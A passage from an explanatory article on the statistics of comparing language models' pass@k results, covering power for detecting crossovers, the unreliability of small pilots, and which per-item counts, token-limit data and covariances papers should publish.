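The rule of 3.39 standard errors is an approximation, but it agrees with simulation. For DeepScaleR's study of 1,060 items, the same reasoning gives a 72% chance of establishing a deficit as large as the one observed at k = 128. Yang's simulations also give a 72% chance of establishing the crossover, since the early lead is almost certain to be detected. For a single score, the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items are needed to detect a chosen gap with 80% power. It can also simulate models whose results are linked on some share of the items.

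The pilot is the weakest part of the plan. Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large when the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. Pilots are even less reliable at large budgets. DeepScaleR and its base differed at k = 128 on only 45 of 1,060 items, so a pilot of 40 similar items would contain fewer than two such items on average. It is safer to also estimate the variance from published counts for a similar pair of models, and use the larger of the two estimates. The pilot attempts can stay in the final data if the evaluator chooses the design from the variances alone, without looking at which model is ahead.

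### What a paper should publish

The most useful data to publish are the numbers of successes and attempts for each model on each item. These counts determine every item's estimated pass@k curve, so they are enough to recompute the difference curve, the band and the dominance test. For two models and 1,060 items with the same number of attempts, that means only 2,120 success counts. Each item needs the same label for every model so that the results can be paired with those of a model tested later. The labels can be anonymous, so a benchmark with secret questions can still release them. Yang published item-level results, as did Zhou and colleagues, and Wang asks leaderboards to do the same, ideally with several attempts per item.

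Counts alone do not reveal everything that could change the conclusion. A paper should also give:

- the token limit, how many of each model's attempts hit it on each item, and how many of those failed;
- the prompt, sampling settings and scoring code;
- the source of each item, so that others can resample groups of related items;
- the target, K, the grid of budgets and the number of comparisons planned, and whether the authors fixed them before seeing results.

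The token figures need to be per item. To check whether cut-off responses could explain DeepScaleR's crossover, Yang needed the number of failed, cut-off attempts at each problem. The logs were incomplete for two problems, so Yang had to use upper and lower bounds in the calculation. When the budget is measured in tokens, the equivalent of the success count is the number of tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded or, if it never succeeded, when and why it stopped.

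Researchers who cannot release item-level results can publish the estimated differences and their covariance matrix over the chosen budgets. For ten budgets, the matrix has 55 distinct numbers. A reader can simulate normal errors with those covariances to obtain the critical value for the band. Ten separate error bars omit the covariances needed for this calculation. The reader would still need item-level results to check for related items or make comparisons with new models.
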